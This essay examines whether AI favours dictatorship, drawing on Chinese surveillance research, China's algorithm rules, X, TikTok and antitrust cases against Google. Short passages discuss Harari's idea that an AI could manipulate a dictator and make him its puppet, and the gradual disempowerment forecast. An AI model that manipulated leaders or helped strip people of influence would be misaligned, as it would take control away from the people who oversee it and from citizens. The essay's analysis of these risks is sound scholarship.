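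Democracies have biased data too. Farrell and colleagues think the difference is that people in a democracy can see some of the bias and protest against it, as Derek Mobley did when he sued Workday. In an autocracy the bias may remain invisible, especially to the people at the top. This is a real advantage for democracies, though it can work slowly. Robodebt ran for more than four years in Australia despite the country's free courts and newspapers.

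### Watching people instead of asking them

One counterargument is that a dictator can learn about people without asking them. Phones record where they go, payment systems record what they buy, and cameras record whom they meet. Frightened people may lie in a survey, but they still have to buy food and travel to work, and these activities leave records.

Observation can expose some lies. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their lights at night. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%. Officials can falsify steel production figures much more easily than they can increase the light from a whole province. A dictator could use satellites and AI to check what his governors tell him,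 which would considerably weaken the objection about false data.

It is hard to tell what people think by watching them. An empty square may mean that people are content or that they are afraid. In Romania under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, the secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, according to Harari's interview in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. That was roughly one agent or informer for every fifty Romanians. But when Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest on 21 December 1989 to show that the country was behind him, the crowd jeered him. He was executed four days later.

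People who know that software is watching them also change their behaviour, which makes the data less informative. Yang examined this in a working paper, *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, using software that learns to censor Chinese social media. The software was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and did particularly badly in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought. More data of the same kind didn't easily solve the problem, but uncensored material from outside China helped.

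A dictator can repress people without understanding them. If the police use facial recognition to identify someone at a protest, they can arrest her that evening without knowing why she went.

### What facial recognition did in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats with records of nearly three million government contracts. It also identifies 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition software. One police contract, in Heilongjiang Province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

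In the quarter after unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras. They later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hires were for desk jobs.

It is harder to show that the software reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might find more protests in places with more AI even if the AI worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police software can't change. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain helps to predict whether a place will have unrest too. They tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought a lot of AI than where they had bought little.

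An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of AI the police had bought, a large but not extreme difference between places, reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combination of AI and cameras halved it, but cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce it either, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to some local governments being richer or better run.

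The estimated reduction is 28% after adjusting for differences in local population, income and government revenue, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 54%. The data on unrest come from the news, which the Chinese state controls. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and found similar numbers in data from Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster. But if police with better software also became better at keeping protests out of the news, part of the measured reduction would be in reporting rather than in unrest.

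The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The contracts gave the companies revenue and probably access to police data, which they could use to develop other products. These companies were also more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts came from other government bodies in similar places.

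This supports part of premise 5, since data that a state collects to control people can also be useful for innovation. But a count of products doesn't show how good or original they were. The study covers only facial recognition, so it can't show whether the contracts drew money and engineers away from other fields. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. They point out that state demand can support innovation in democracies too, as American military research did with the internet.

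The innovation came from private companies rather than central planning. Hundreds of local governments bought the companies' software, and the companies went on to sell other products to shops and foreign customers. China's rulers had a monopoly on political power but left much of the search for useful products to the market. The study is therefore much better evidence that AI helps a dictatorship control people than that it helps one run an economy from the centre.

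### Whether the dictator would stay in charge

Harari has become less sure that dictators will benefit from AI. In his interview with Spotmedia, he says autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates, who could overthrow them or turn them into puppets. A dictator who gives AI too much power may become its puppet. His usual methods wouldn't help him, since he can't send an AI to the gulag, as Philosophy Now notes in its review of *Nexus*.

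In *Nexus*, Harari compares this danger to that faced by the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news from Rome. Sejanus decided what reached the emperor and so gained much of his power. An AI system that summarised every report for a dictator would be in a similar position, as would a security chief who controlled the system. The security chief seems the more immediate threat because he already wants power.

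Harari thinks democracies are harder to capture in this way. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". The argument is sound as long as these institutions get their information from different sources. If the president, the judges and the editors all relied on the same AI assistant, having several institutions would offer less protection, just as a job applicant gains little from applying to ten employers who use the same screening software.

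These doubts count against premise 5 because they give a dictator a reason not to use central processing fully, even if it is efficient. He might keep several rival agencies with separate data, as dictators have often done with their secret police, and he would then lose some of the advantage of putting everything in one database.

### Repression and the economy compared

AI is more useful for repression than for running an economy partly because repression can work despite many more mistakes. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 protest organisers, and a program identifies 90% of them but also wrongly identifies 1% of everyone else. Its list would contain 900 organisers and 9,990 innocent people. No independent court could convict people on that basis. A dictator might detain everyone on the list and consider it worthwhile, because he would have caught most of the organisers and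 frightened their neighbours. But bad data can undermine repression too, because some of the innocent people and their families might turn against him.

Errors have different consequences in economic planning. If a planner sends steel to the wrong factory, the tractors it was needed for don't get built, however afraid people are. Planners need accurate information about costs and needs, and fear makes people less willing to provide it.

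Premise 5 is well supported for repression. Software can do much of the watching that used to require informers, and the Chinese evidence suggests that it reduces unrest and the need for new police officers. According to Harari, Iran's hijab law used to be difficult to enforce, but the state now uses facial-recognition cameras to identify women who drive without a hijab and can then confiscate their cars.

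The claim that AI makes centralised rule more efficient is weak when applied to running an economy. Computers have removed much of the difficulty of calculating a plan, and sensors and satellites make some lies easier to catch. But AI does less to reveal what people want before anyone has offered it to them, and it doesn't make a dictator want the right things. Harari treats slow information processing as a major handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, and it probably was one, but faster processing leaves these other two problems largely in place.

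However, a dictatorship can last without overtaking democracies. Harari assumes that the more efficient system tends to spread, but AI could instead help dictators by making it easier to stay in power. Chinese companies already export surveillance software to other autocracies. Dictatorships might then survive for longer, and in more countries, while remaining poorer than democracies.

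## Who commands a ranking system, and when that amounts to dictatorship

A police force that buys facial-recognition cameras decides where to point them, but it is harder to say who commands a ranking system. Engineers set the weights, but an owner can overrule them, and a government may be able to overrule the owner. Harari's argument ends in dictatorship only if premise 6 is true and a few firms or governments control these systems unchecked, so it matters who the dictator would be.

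### Dictatorship, market dominance and domination

A dictator makes decisions that bind everyone in a territory, can enforce them with police and soldiers, and answers to no court, parliament or electorate that could stop or remove him. He is still a dictator if he holds elections he could not lose. Harari points out in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that dictators keep elections as a facade and win them with 90% of the vote.

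Market dominance is a much narrower power than dictatorship. In a 1978 case about bananas, the European Court of Justice defined it as economic strength that lets a company behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. Google has this power in search, since it could make its results worse for three months and lose hardly any revenue.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the standard modern account of domination in *Republicanism* (1997). One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to take the other's interests into account. Pettit's best-known example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood. The British publisher that negotiated cautiously with Google, because it didn't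 know what might affect its ranking, was behaving a little like the slave.

Ranking one page above another is not always interference, just as a librarian does not always interfere with readers by recommending one book over another. In later work, Pettit says that people can interfere with a choice by removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. A search engine comes close to removing an option when it hides a page from someone who is looking for it, and it misrepresents an option when it wrongly presents its owner's product as the best match.

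A person or company can have one of these kinds of power without having all of them. A water company with a regional monopoly has market dominance, but it has little arbitrary power over households if a regulator caps its prices and the law forbids it to cut off their water. X has far fewer users than Facebook, yet its owner can dominate a journalist whose whole audience is on X. He doesn't rule her, because he can't tax or imprison her. A king with absolute power would be a dictator, and would dominate newspaper editors, even if he never interfered with their papers.

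### The state: China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's government has gone furthest in telling companies how to rank. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover feeds, search results, trending topics and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, note that the draft put only the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, in charge, while the final version added other authorities, including the industry ministry.

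Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Communist Party phrase for cheerful and loyal content. Under another article, they must put such content where most people will see it, such as the front page and lists of trending searches. Companies may not manipulate those lists to influence public opinion, so the government claims a power over rankings that it denies to them. Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions* explains that companies must also file with the authorities the algorithm of any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

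Many of the other rules protect users. Companies must explain the basic principles of their algorithms and let people turn off personalized recommendations. They may not design algorithms that encourage addiction or charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Chinese users therefore have some protection against arbitrary treatment by platforms, but none against the government that wrote the rules.

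Fines for many violations are capped at 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), a trivial sum for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The regulator has relied more on campaigns and direct orders. In November 2024 it started a campaign whose targets included feeds that show people only more of what they already like. In September 2025 it announced penalties for the platforms Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu because their trending lists had carried too much celebrity gossip. These orders concerned what belongs at the top of a list rather than banned opinions.

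Another campaign began in January 2026 with a list of forbidden practices for delivery, ride-hailing and shopping platforms. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* reports the regulator's claim that major companies had made 63 changes by May, such as largely ending fines for late deliveries. But compliance was incomplete, and the regulator complained that some platforms had corrected only selected problems or were reluctant to act before their competitors did.

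A state can also decide what there is to rank by removing material. Cowhig (2026) translates an article in which the propaganda official Zhuang Rongwen says that clean-up campaigns removed 828 million items from the Chinese internet between 2021 and 2025, or about 450,000 a day. His figure covers all kinds of illegal and "undesirable" material, so it doesn't measure political censorship alone.

China meets the definition of a dictatorship, since voters can't remove the Communist Party and the courts answer to it. Whether it is a digital dictatorship depends on how much of the Party's rule rests on data and software. The Party had governed for half a century before anyone in China used a ranked feed, and the study of facial recognition and unrest did not attribute most of the country's stability to AI. China was therefore a dictatorship before it took command of ranking systems, the reverse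 of Harari's route from within, in which ranking systems lead to dictatorship.

### The owner: Musk at X

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, for $44 billion in October 2022 and took it off the stock market. He made himself the sole director, so no board could overrule him.

The technology newsletter Platformer reported that during the Super Bowl in February 2023, a post by President Biden supporting the Philadelphia Eagles got about 29 million views, while a similar post by Musk got about 9 million. It also reported that Twitter engineers worked through the night on what they understood to be a problem, and that by the next afternoon the software was multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received more than their normal reach, but many users found their feeds full of them that week.

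Other changes affected rivals and publishers. In April 2023 Twitter stopped people from liking or reposting posts that linked to Substack, which had just announced a competing service. Twitter reversed this within days. In November 2024 a user complained that X was giving less prominence to posts with links, and Musk advised putting the link in a reply. A newspaper that relied on X for readers could have lost many of them without knowing why.

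The evidence that Musk changed the ranking for political reasons is weaker. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, found in a 2024 working paper that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after 13 July 2024, much more than views of the other political accounts they compared. Musk endorsed Donald Trump that day, after a gunman shot Trump at a rally. He might have ordered a change to the ranking, but people also suddenly had more reason to read his posts. Outsiders can't separate the two explanations without X's internal records, and the feed experiment on X doesn't help because it didn't test anyone's intentions.

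Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, object to Pettit's view, arguing that power nobody is likely to use takes away little freedom. Their objection has some force for a search engine whose managers never touch individual results. It is much weaker for X, whose owner, Elon Musk, has intervened repeatedly, sometimes within hours. People who depend on X for an audience are subject to domination, even if Musk never interferes with most of them.

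### TikTok's divided command

Nobody has that kind of control over TikTok in the United States. American politicians feared that China's government could use ByteDance to spy on Americans or manipulate what they saw. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to the US market. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over parts of the app in January 2026.

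ByteDance keeps 19.9% of TikTok's US joint venture. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, hold 15% each. Together they have 45%, so they need other investors' support for a majority. Retail TouchPoints reports that the joint venture is responsible for American users' data, algorithm security and content moderation, while TikTok's global company still runs advertising and shopping in the US.

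ByteDance also appears to have kept the algorithm. Tech Policy Press' *Mandated TikTok Transparency Is Needed to Protect US Users* argues that the company will license it to the joint venture, which will train it further on American data, and that a bias already in the software might survive the retraining. Oracle can audit the algorithm, but it can't change it alone or block updates based on ByteDance's intellectual property. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Markey describes how ByteDance could exploit this by disguising a harmful change as an urgent security update, which the joint venture would find hard to delay.

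Users immediately accused TikTok's new American owners of political bias. They complained that TikTok was hiding criticism of Trump, and some had trouble posting videos about immigration raids in Minneapolis. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. IBTimes UK's *Is Your FYP Being Filtered?* reports that California opened an investigation. Know Your Meme's *TikTok Political Content Censorship by U.S. Government Allegations* describes one early piece of evidence, a set of screenshots showing that TikTok had removed comments such as "free Palestine". The screenshots appeared on 21 January, two days before the company announced the joint venture, and they concern how TikTok removed comments rather than how it ranked videos.

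Researchers who looked for censorship on TikTok found no evidence of it, according to Allyn (2026). One of them, Guinaudeau, told him that they would notice if TikTok stopped showing political videos altogether, but that subtle changes were "nearly impossible" to detect without more data. The claim of bias remains unproven, and users have no good way to rule it out.

TikTok's owners share control of it, which makes it harder for one person to do with TikTok what Musk did with X. But this protects users only if the owners disagree, and they all have a reason to please President Trump. He decided not to enforce the 2024 law while they negotiated, and he then approved the deal. In September 2025 he said he would make TikTok "100% MAGA" if he could, though he added that everyone would be treated fairly.

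### Nobody: when the target is the problem

A ranking system may also produce results that neither its owner nor its users want. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to reward posts that people discussed with each other, hoping to bring friends and families closer. Internal documents published by The Wall Street Journal in 2021 show that angry posts did particularly well. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had made their posts more negative as a result, and one party's staff estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook had not asked the parties to do this, and they disliked doing it.

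People at Facebook were still in command of the ranking system. Facebook had counted an angry emoji as worth five likes, and in 2020 it cut the emoji's weight to zero, a change its managers could have made years earlier. According to The Washington Post, users saw less misinformation after the cut and were just as active as before.

TikTok's managers reportedly made a more deliberate choice. In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office, senators cite reports that TikTok developed a change to protect users from harmful content, then withheld it from millions of them, including children, to find out whether it would cost money. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) explains that the concern was "rabbit holes", where the feed shows a user more and more videos on one subject, such as extreme dieting. If the reports are right,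 people at TikTok decided to keep the software optimizing for a harmful target.

#### Harari on tools and agents

In 2018 Harari feared AI because it would obey its human masters, but since *Nexus* he has described it as an agent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay about the book, he observes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, while AI can. At Davos in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

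Who could count as a dictator depends on whether a ranking system is a tool or an agent. Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, so a flood can ruin a farmer but can't dominate him. If the system is a tool, any domination must therefore come from the people who control it. If it is an agent, it could in principle dominate people itself.

"Agent" can mean two things, however. In a weak sense, software is an agent if it chooses actions that nobody specified one by one. Harari's examples of programs that decide on loans and job applications fit this sense, and so does every feed algorithm. In a stronger sense, an agent has aims of its own and may resist when people try to change them. Harari needs this stronger sense to argue that the system itself is the ruler. Facebook's feed was not an agent in this sense, because an engineer could change the weight of an emoji and the software applied the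 new weight. More capable AI systems might be agents in the stronger sense.

Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, an article in a company newsletter, objects that Harari's language "quietly absolves the agents who actually decide". If a feed spreads outrage because outrage brings in money, executives chose to make money that way, and a government can change their incentives. This objection works well for today's feeds, as the emoji example shows. It is less convincing if any executive who chose differently would lose out to competitors.

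#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how competition of this kind could cause people to lose their influence without any person or machine trying to seize power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, decide and take part. As AI gets better and cheaper at these things, firms and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't. Institutions then have less reason to look after people they no longer need.

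Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 tax dollars from wages. If half the workers go on strike, it loses 40 dollars and has to listen. If it instead gets 90 dollars from AI companies and 10 from wages, the same strike costs it only 5 dollars. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to reverse the change through politics.

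The argument applies to ranking too. A platform that drives away its users loses advertising money, because advertisers pay for the attention of people who buy things. If AI assistants did most of the buying, the platform would have less reason to care what people thought of it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, replies that people can lose their wages but keep their wealth. Humans would still own the companies and the machines, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Most people own little, so power could end up with a small group, but it is hard to see why that group would lose it too. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states, and if their AI advisers were truthful, they would get plenty of warning. The writer guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is about ten times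 less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its developers intend.

One answer is that good advice doesn't remove conflicts between the people who receive it. In a comment in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might make ever more sophisticated threats. He isn't certain whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

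Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or demand new laws, and technology has rarely advanced for long without such conflicts. He is probably right that their influence is unlikely to decline smoothly. But if the argument behind these scenarios is correct, strikes lose their force as the decline goes on, so it matters a great deal how early people resist.

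Gradual disempowerment is a forecast. It does not describe any ranking system in use today, since all of them still depend on people who click, buy and post. The critics' most plausible version would end in rule by a few owners and officials, which could well be a dictatorship. If nobody were in control, there would be no dictator, though people would still have lost control of their institutions.

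### Whether private ranking can be dictatorship

Musk and Google's managers have no police, which is the plainest reason not to call them dictators. Musk could decide what Brazilians saw on X, but he could not stop a court from blocking the site. In August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered internet providers to block X because the company had defied court orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Musk called the judge a dictator. X came back in October, after it complied and paid its fines.

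Brazilians could also use other services, and Bluesky, which is similar to X, gained more than two million users in about a week. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that many American employers rule their workers like dictators, and that denying this because workers can quit is like saying Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Her comparison is a good warning against assuming that any right to leave rules out dictatorship. But emigrating meant leaving home and often family, which is a much greater loss than giving up an app like X.

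Leaving can still be harder than it seems. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The students wanted an average of $59 if the others stayed on it, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Many were therefore using an app they wished did not exist, because each would have missed out by leaving alone.

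Leaving a platform or going to court also limits an owner's power only if people know that something has happened. A newspaper can't sue over a demotion it hasn't noticed, and a TikTok user can't leave in protest at a change that researchers can't detect. Secrecy makes an owner's power over users more arbitrary, because he doesn't have to justify changes nobody can see, though it doesn't give him the power to rule.

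An alliance between an owner and a government is more dangerous, because the government has the police that the owner lacks. Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024 and then worked in Trump's administration. When they quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, which suggests that the president was the stronger partner. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi owned the three largest private television channels and was prime minister three times. He still lost the elections of 1996 and 2006 and left office. His channels gave him an unfair advantage, but Italy remained a democracy because judges, rival parties and voters could still act against him.

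The same test applies to ranking. China's government commands ranking systems and is a dictatorship, but it was one before it had them. X dominates people who depend on it for an audience, and Google dominates publishers that can't survive without it, but neither company rules a country. TikTok's American owners may have similar power over people who earn their living on the app, if the owners can agree on how to use it. A music app neither rules nor dominates a listener who can replace it in five minutes, even if it chooses all her songs. An owner and a government together could turn domination into dictatorship, but only if they also stopped the courts from ruling against them and voters from removing the government.

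## Whether law, competition and user choice can limit control over ranking

In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had broken the law to keep its dominance in search, so at least one court could still act against the largest search company. According to premise 6, existing checks do not disperse the control that a few firms or governments have over ranking systems and data. A check can weaken the premise by reducing concentration, reducing secrecy, or making it easier for people to leave a ranking they dislike, and it can do one of these without the others. If Google had to publish every signal it uses, publishers would understand its rankings better, but searchers would have no more search engines to choose from.

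### The American case against Google

U.S. law allows a company to have a monopoly but not to keep it by shutting out rivals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had done this through contracts paying phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make Google the default search engine, the one people use unless they change a setting. The payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

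Being the default search engine brought Google more queries, and the queries brought more data on what people click. Google used the data to improve its results, earned more from advertising and could then outbid its rivals for the next default contracts. On phones it had 94.9% of searches, while Bing had 1.3%. The case was about the contracts that made Google the default, and the court made no finding that Google ranked websites unfairly.

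In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, decided on the remedies. Google may no longer make exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini assistant. It must give qualified competitors some of its data on its search index and on what users do. It must also supply them with search results and advertisements (called syndication), so that a new search engine can offer good results while it builds its own technology. The judgment lasts six years. In a later opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia added that competitors must show every year that they still qualify, because a company might take the data and give up its plans to compete.

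Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He wrote that Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to break the law, and that Chrome depends so heavily on Google's infrastructure that a sale would probably make the browser worse. He also allowed Google to keep paying for defaults, as long as the contracts aren't exclusive.

Mehta acknowledged that his decision not to ban the payments left much of the original problem in place. He feared that a ban would help Google at first. An Apple executive testified that Apple would still have to pick Google because it was best for customers, in which case Google would keep the default and save the $20 billion. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and depends largely on Google's payments, feared that a ban might put it out of business. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

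Data sharing may not change much by itself. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if Bing had Google's data on rare queries, its users would click a result 24.8% of the time instead of 23.5%, and its market share would change by only about 1%. The study covered searches on computers, where Bing is already fairly good. Mehta thought Bing might gain more on phones, where it is much further behind Google.

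#### The judge's reliance on AI rivals

Mehta accepted modest remedies partly because he expected AI companies to compete with Google. No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. The Apple executive said at that hearing that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. Investors who had avoided search companies were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Mehta hoped that a company with a better product could win default places even if Google could still bid for them.

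The evidence before him was mixed. The number of Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the company introduced AI Overviews, so AI may also have strengthened its position. If people do leave Google for chatbots, control over what they read may end up just as concentrated. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. Google's estimates of daily queries to six chatbots in March 2025 give ChatGPT a share of about 70%. These figures are old for a fast-moving market, but they show that a new technology can replace one dominant company with another.

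The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that by late May Google had not yet had to share any data, because the technical committee Mehta set up had not settled the licence terms or the privacy safeguards. Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026) reports that in November the committee told Mehta that Google could syndicate results to AI companies while blocking their use for grounding. A chatbot could then show Google's links but not use them to write its answers, and writing answers is probably the use AI companies want most.

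Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple chose it "fair and square" and that it shouldn't have to give its data to AI companies, which it considers hugely successful already. The states that sued want the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default. Without a ban, they argue in a brief quoted by Dreid (2026) in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, but the court scheduled it for January 2027, Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*.

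If the remedies work, they will reduce concentration in the search market and give people better alternatives to Google. They will do little to reduce secrecy about ranking, because the data will go to competitors and not to the publishers and searchers who want to know why a page ranks where it does. So far nobody has shown that the remedies have reduced Google's market share.

### The British rules on fair ranking

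Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has made rules for how Google ranks search results instead of trying to make the company smaller. Its *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which sets out the rules, is dated 17 June 2026 and comes into force on 17 December. The rules cover unpaid results, including those in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not advertisements.

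Google must rank by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It may not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another commercial deal with it, keeps its content out of Google's AI features or has used its legal rights against the company. It must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to other companies' services. The publishers who suspected that Reddit rose in the rankings because of its data deal could therefore cite these rules, and the CMA has legal powers to demand the evidence.

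Google must give 30 business days' notice, about six weeks, of any change that publishers could respond to by altering their pages. The coupon provider that lost most of its UK turnover would have had that time to move its pages or find other ways to reach customers, though Google could still have made the change. Google must give 15 business days' notice of other significant changes, but only if it can explain them. This exception may prove to be large, because Google's engineers find deep-learning models hard to understand. The more Google relies on these models, the more often it might truthfully say that it can't explain a change.

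If at least 50 publishers complain about the same change within 30 business days, Google must send the details to the CMA. A publisher whose site Google's staff have penalised can ask for reconsideration, and Google must give a substantive answer. If staff have removed the site from the index, the publisher can take the matter to a dispute settlement service.

Google objected that the rules might discourage it from improving its search engine. It wanted to test new and improved features for up to six months without applying the same criteria to its own services, and to extend that period without the CMA's approval. The CMA agreed to six months for new features but not for improvements to existing ones, and Google needs the CMA's approval for any extension. Tests on a small share of searches before a launch are exempt.

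Some publishers wanted the CMA to define "objective", but the CMA thought the ordinary meaning was clear enough. That seems optimistic. A rule that ranks recent vacuum cleaner reviews above older ones is objective in the sense that a computer can apply it to everyone, but it still favours magazines that can afford to update their reviews every month over an expert who tests each machine for a year. The requirement can stop Google from punishing a publisher it dislikes, but Google still decides what makes a page good.

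The British rules mainly reduce secrecy. They also make Google's power over publishers less arbitrary, because Google has to give some reasons and answer complaints. They don't reduce concentration, and a publisher unhappy with Google's answer still has no comparable alternative.

### The European decision on self-preferencing

The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies, a practice known as self-preferencing. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* that Google had done this for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. One of the favoured services was a solitaire game, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*.

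Suppose someone searches for a hotel in Lisbon. If Google puts its own hotel service at the top, with prices and pictures, many people will never reach a rival listed below it, even one with better prices. Position bias then helps Google extend its power from search to hotels. The ban is meant to prevent this, but it doesn't make Google less dominant in search.

The fine was €460 million, about half of the total in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that much revenue in a little over half a day in 2024. The order to stop matters more, because Google risked further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover if it did not comply within 60 days.

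Google had insisted that the changes it made in March 2024 were enough, but in September 2026 it announced new ones. The Indian Express' *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* describes the new layout. One specialised search service, such as Expedia or Booking.com, appears at the top in more detail, followed by two others in less detail. Individual hotels, airlines and restaurants appear below them, without live prices. Google's algorithm still chooses which specialised service gets the best place. The article says Google introduced the changes that day, but Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* says the company gave no exact date for when users would see them.

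Google calls this the largest reduction in quality in the history of its search engine. It says that many users in its tests were dissatisfied and had to retype their queries. It also says that its earlier changes had cut free traffic from Google to European businesses' own booking pages by 30%. These are Google's own figures, and Google designed the pages it complains about. But the objection is plausible. A small hotel that loses direct bookings may have to pay commission to Booking.com, which the Commission also regulates as a dominant platform. A rule that stops Google from favouring itself can therefore move customers from one large company to another.

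European enforcement is also slow, and a hotel site that has lost its visitors may not survive until a case ends. The Commission opened this investigation in March 2024 and took 28 months to reach a decision, which Google can still challenge in court. In an older case, the Commission ruled against Google in 2018 over its terms for putting its apps on Android phones. The final judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), came eight years later and upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion.

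The EU is also trying to reduce concentration. A week before the fine, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced binding measures that give other search engines access to data that only Google can collect on a large scale. Like Mehta's remedies, these measures will help only if rivals use the data to build something people prefer.

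### What users can change for themselves

A second EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, gives people some control over their feeds. Platforms must state in plain language the main parameters of the software that selects what users see, including which criteria matter most and why. They don't have to publish exact weights, so a platform could disclose that it counts likes and replies without saying how much more a reply counts than a like.

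Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their ranking that does not use profiling, meaning automated predictions about a person's interests or behaviour. Facebook can do this with a chronological feed. TikTok offers videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. This option does not rely on predictions about the user, but TikTok still decides how to measure popularity.

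Companies can make a feed without profiling tiresome to use. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed but returned people to the usual one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The court ordered Meta to remember users' choices.

#### Whether people use the options

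Even an option that works may attract few people. About a quarter of the Americans in the feed experiment on X had been using its chronological feed, although anyone could select it. Since 2020, Europe has required Android phones to show a choice screen, where people setting up a phone have to pick a search engine. Google lost an estimated 0.5% to 1.5% of market share as a result, according to one study cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. This small loss was one reason Judge Mehta gave for not ordering choice screens in America.

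People may use Google because they prefer it, but an experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that they may also know too little about the alternatives. Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point when the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, but about a third of the people they paid to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. Many users also never switched back after the researchers changed their default to Bing, perhaps because they weren't paying attention.

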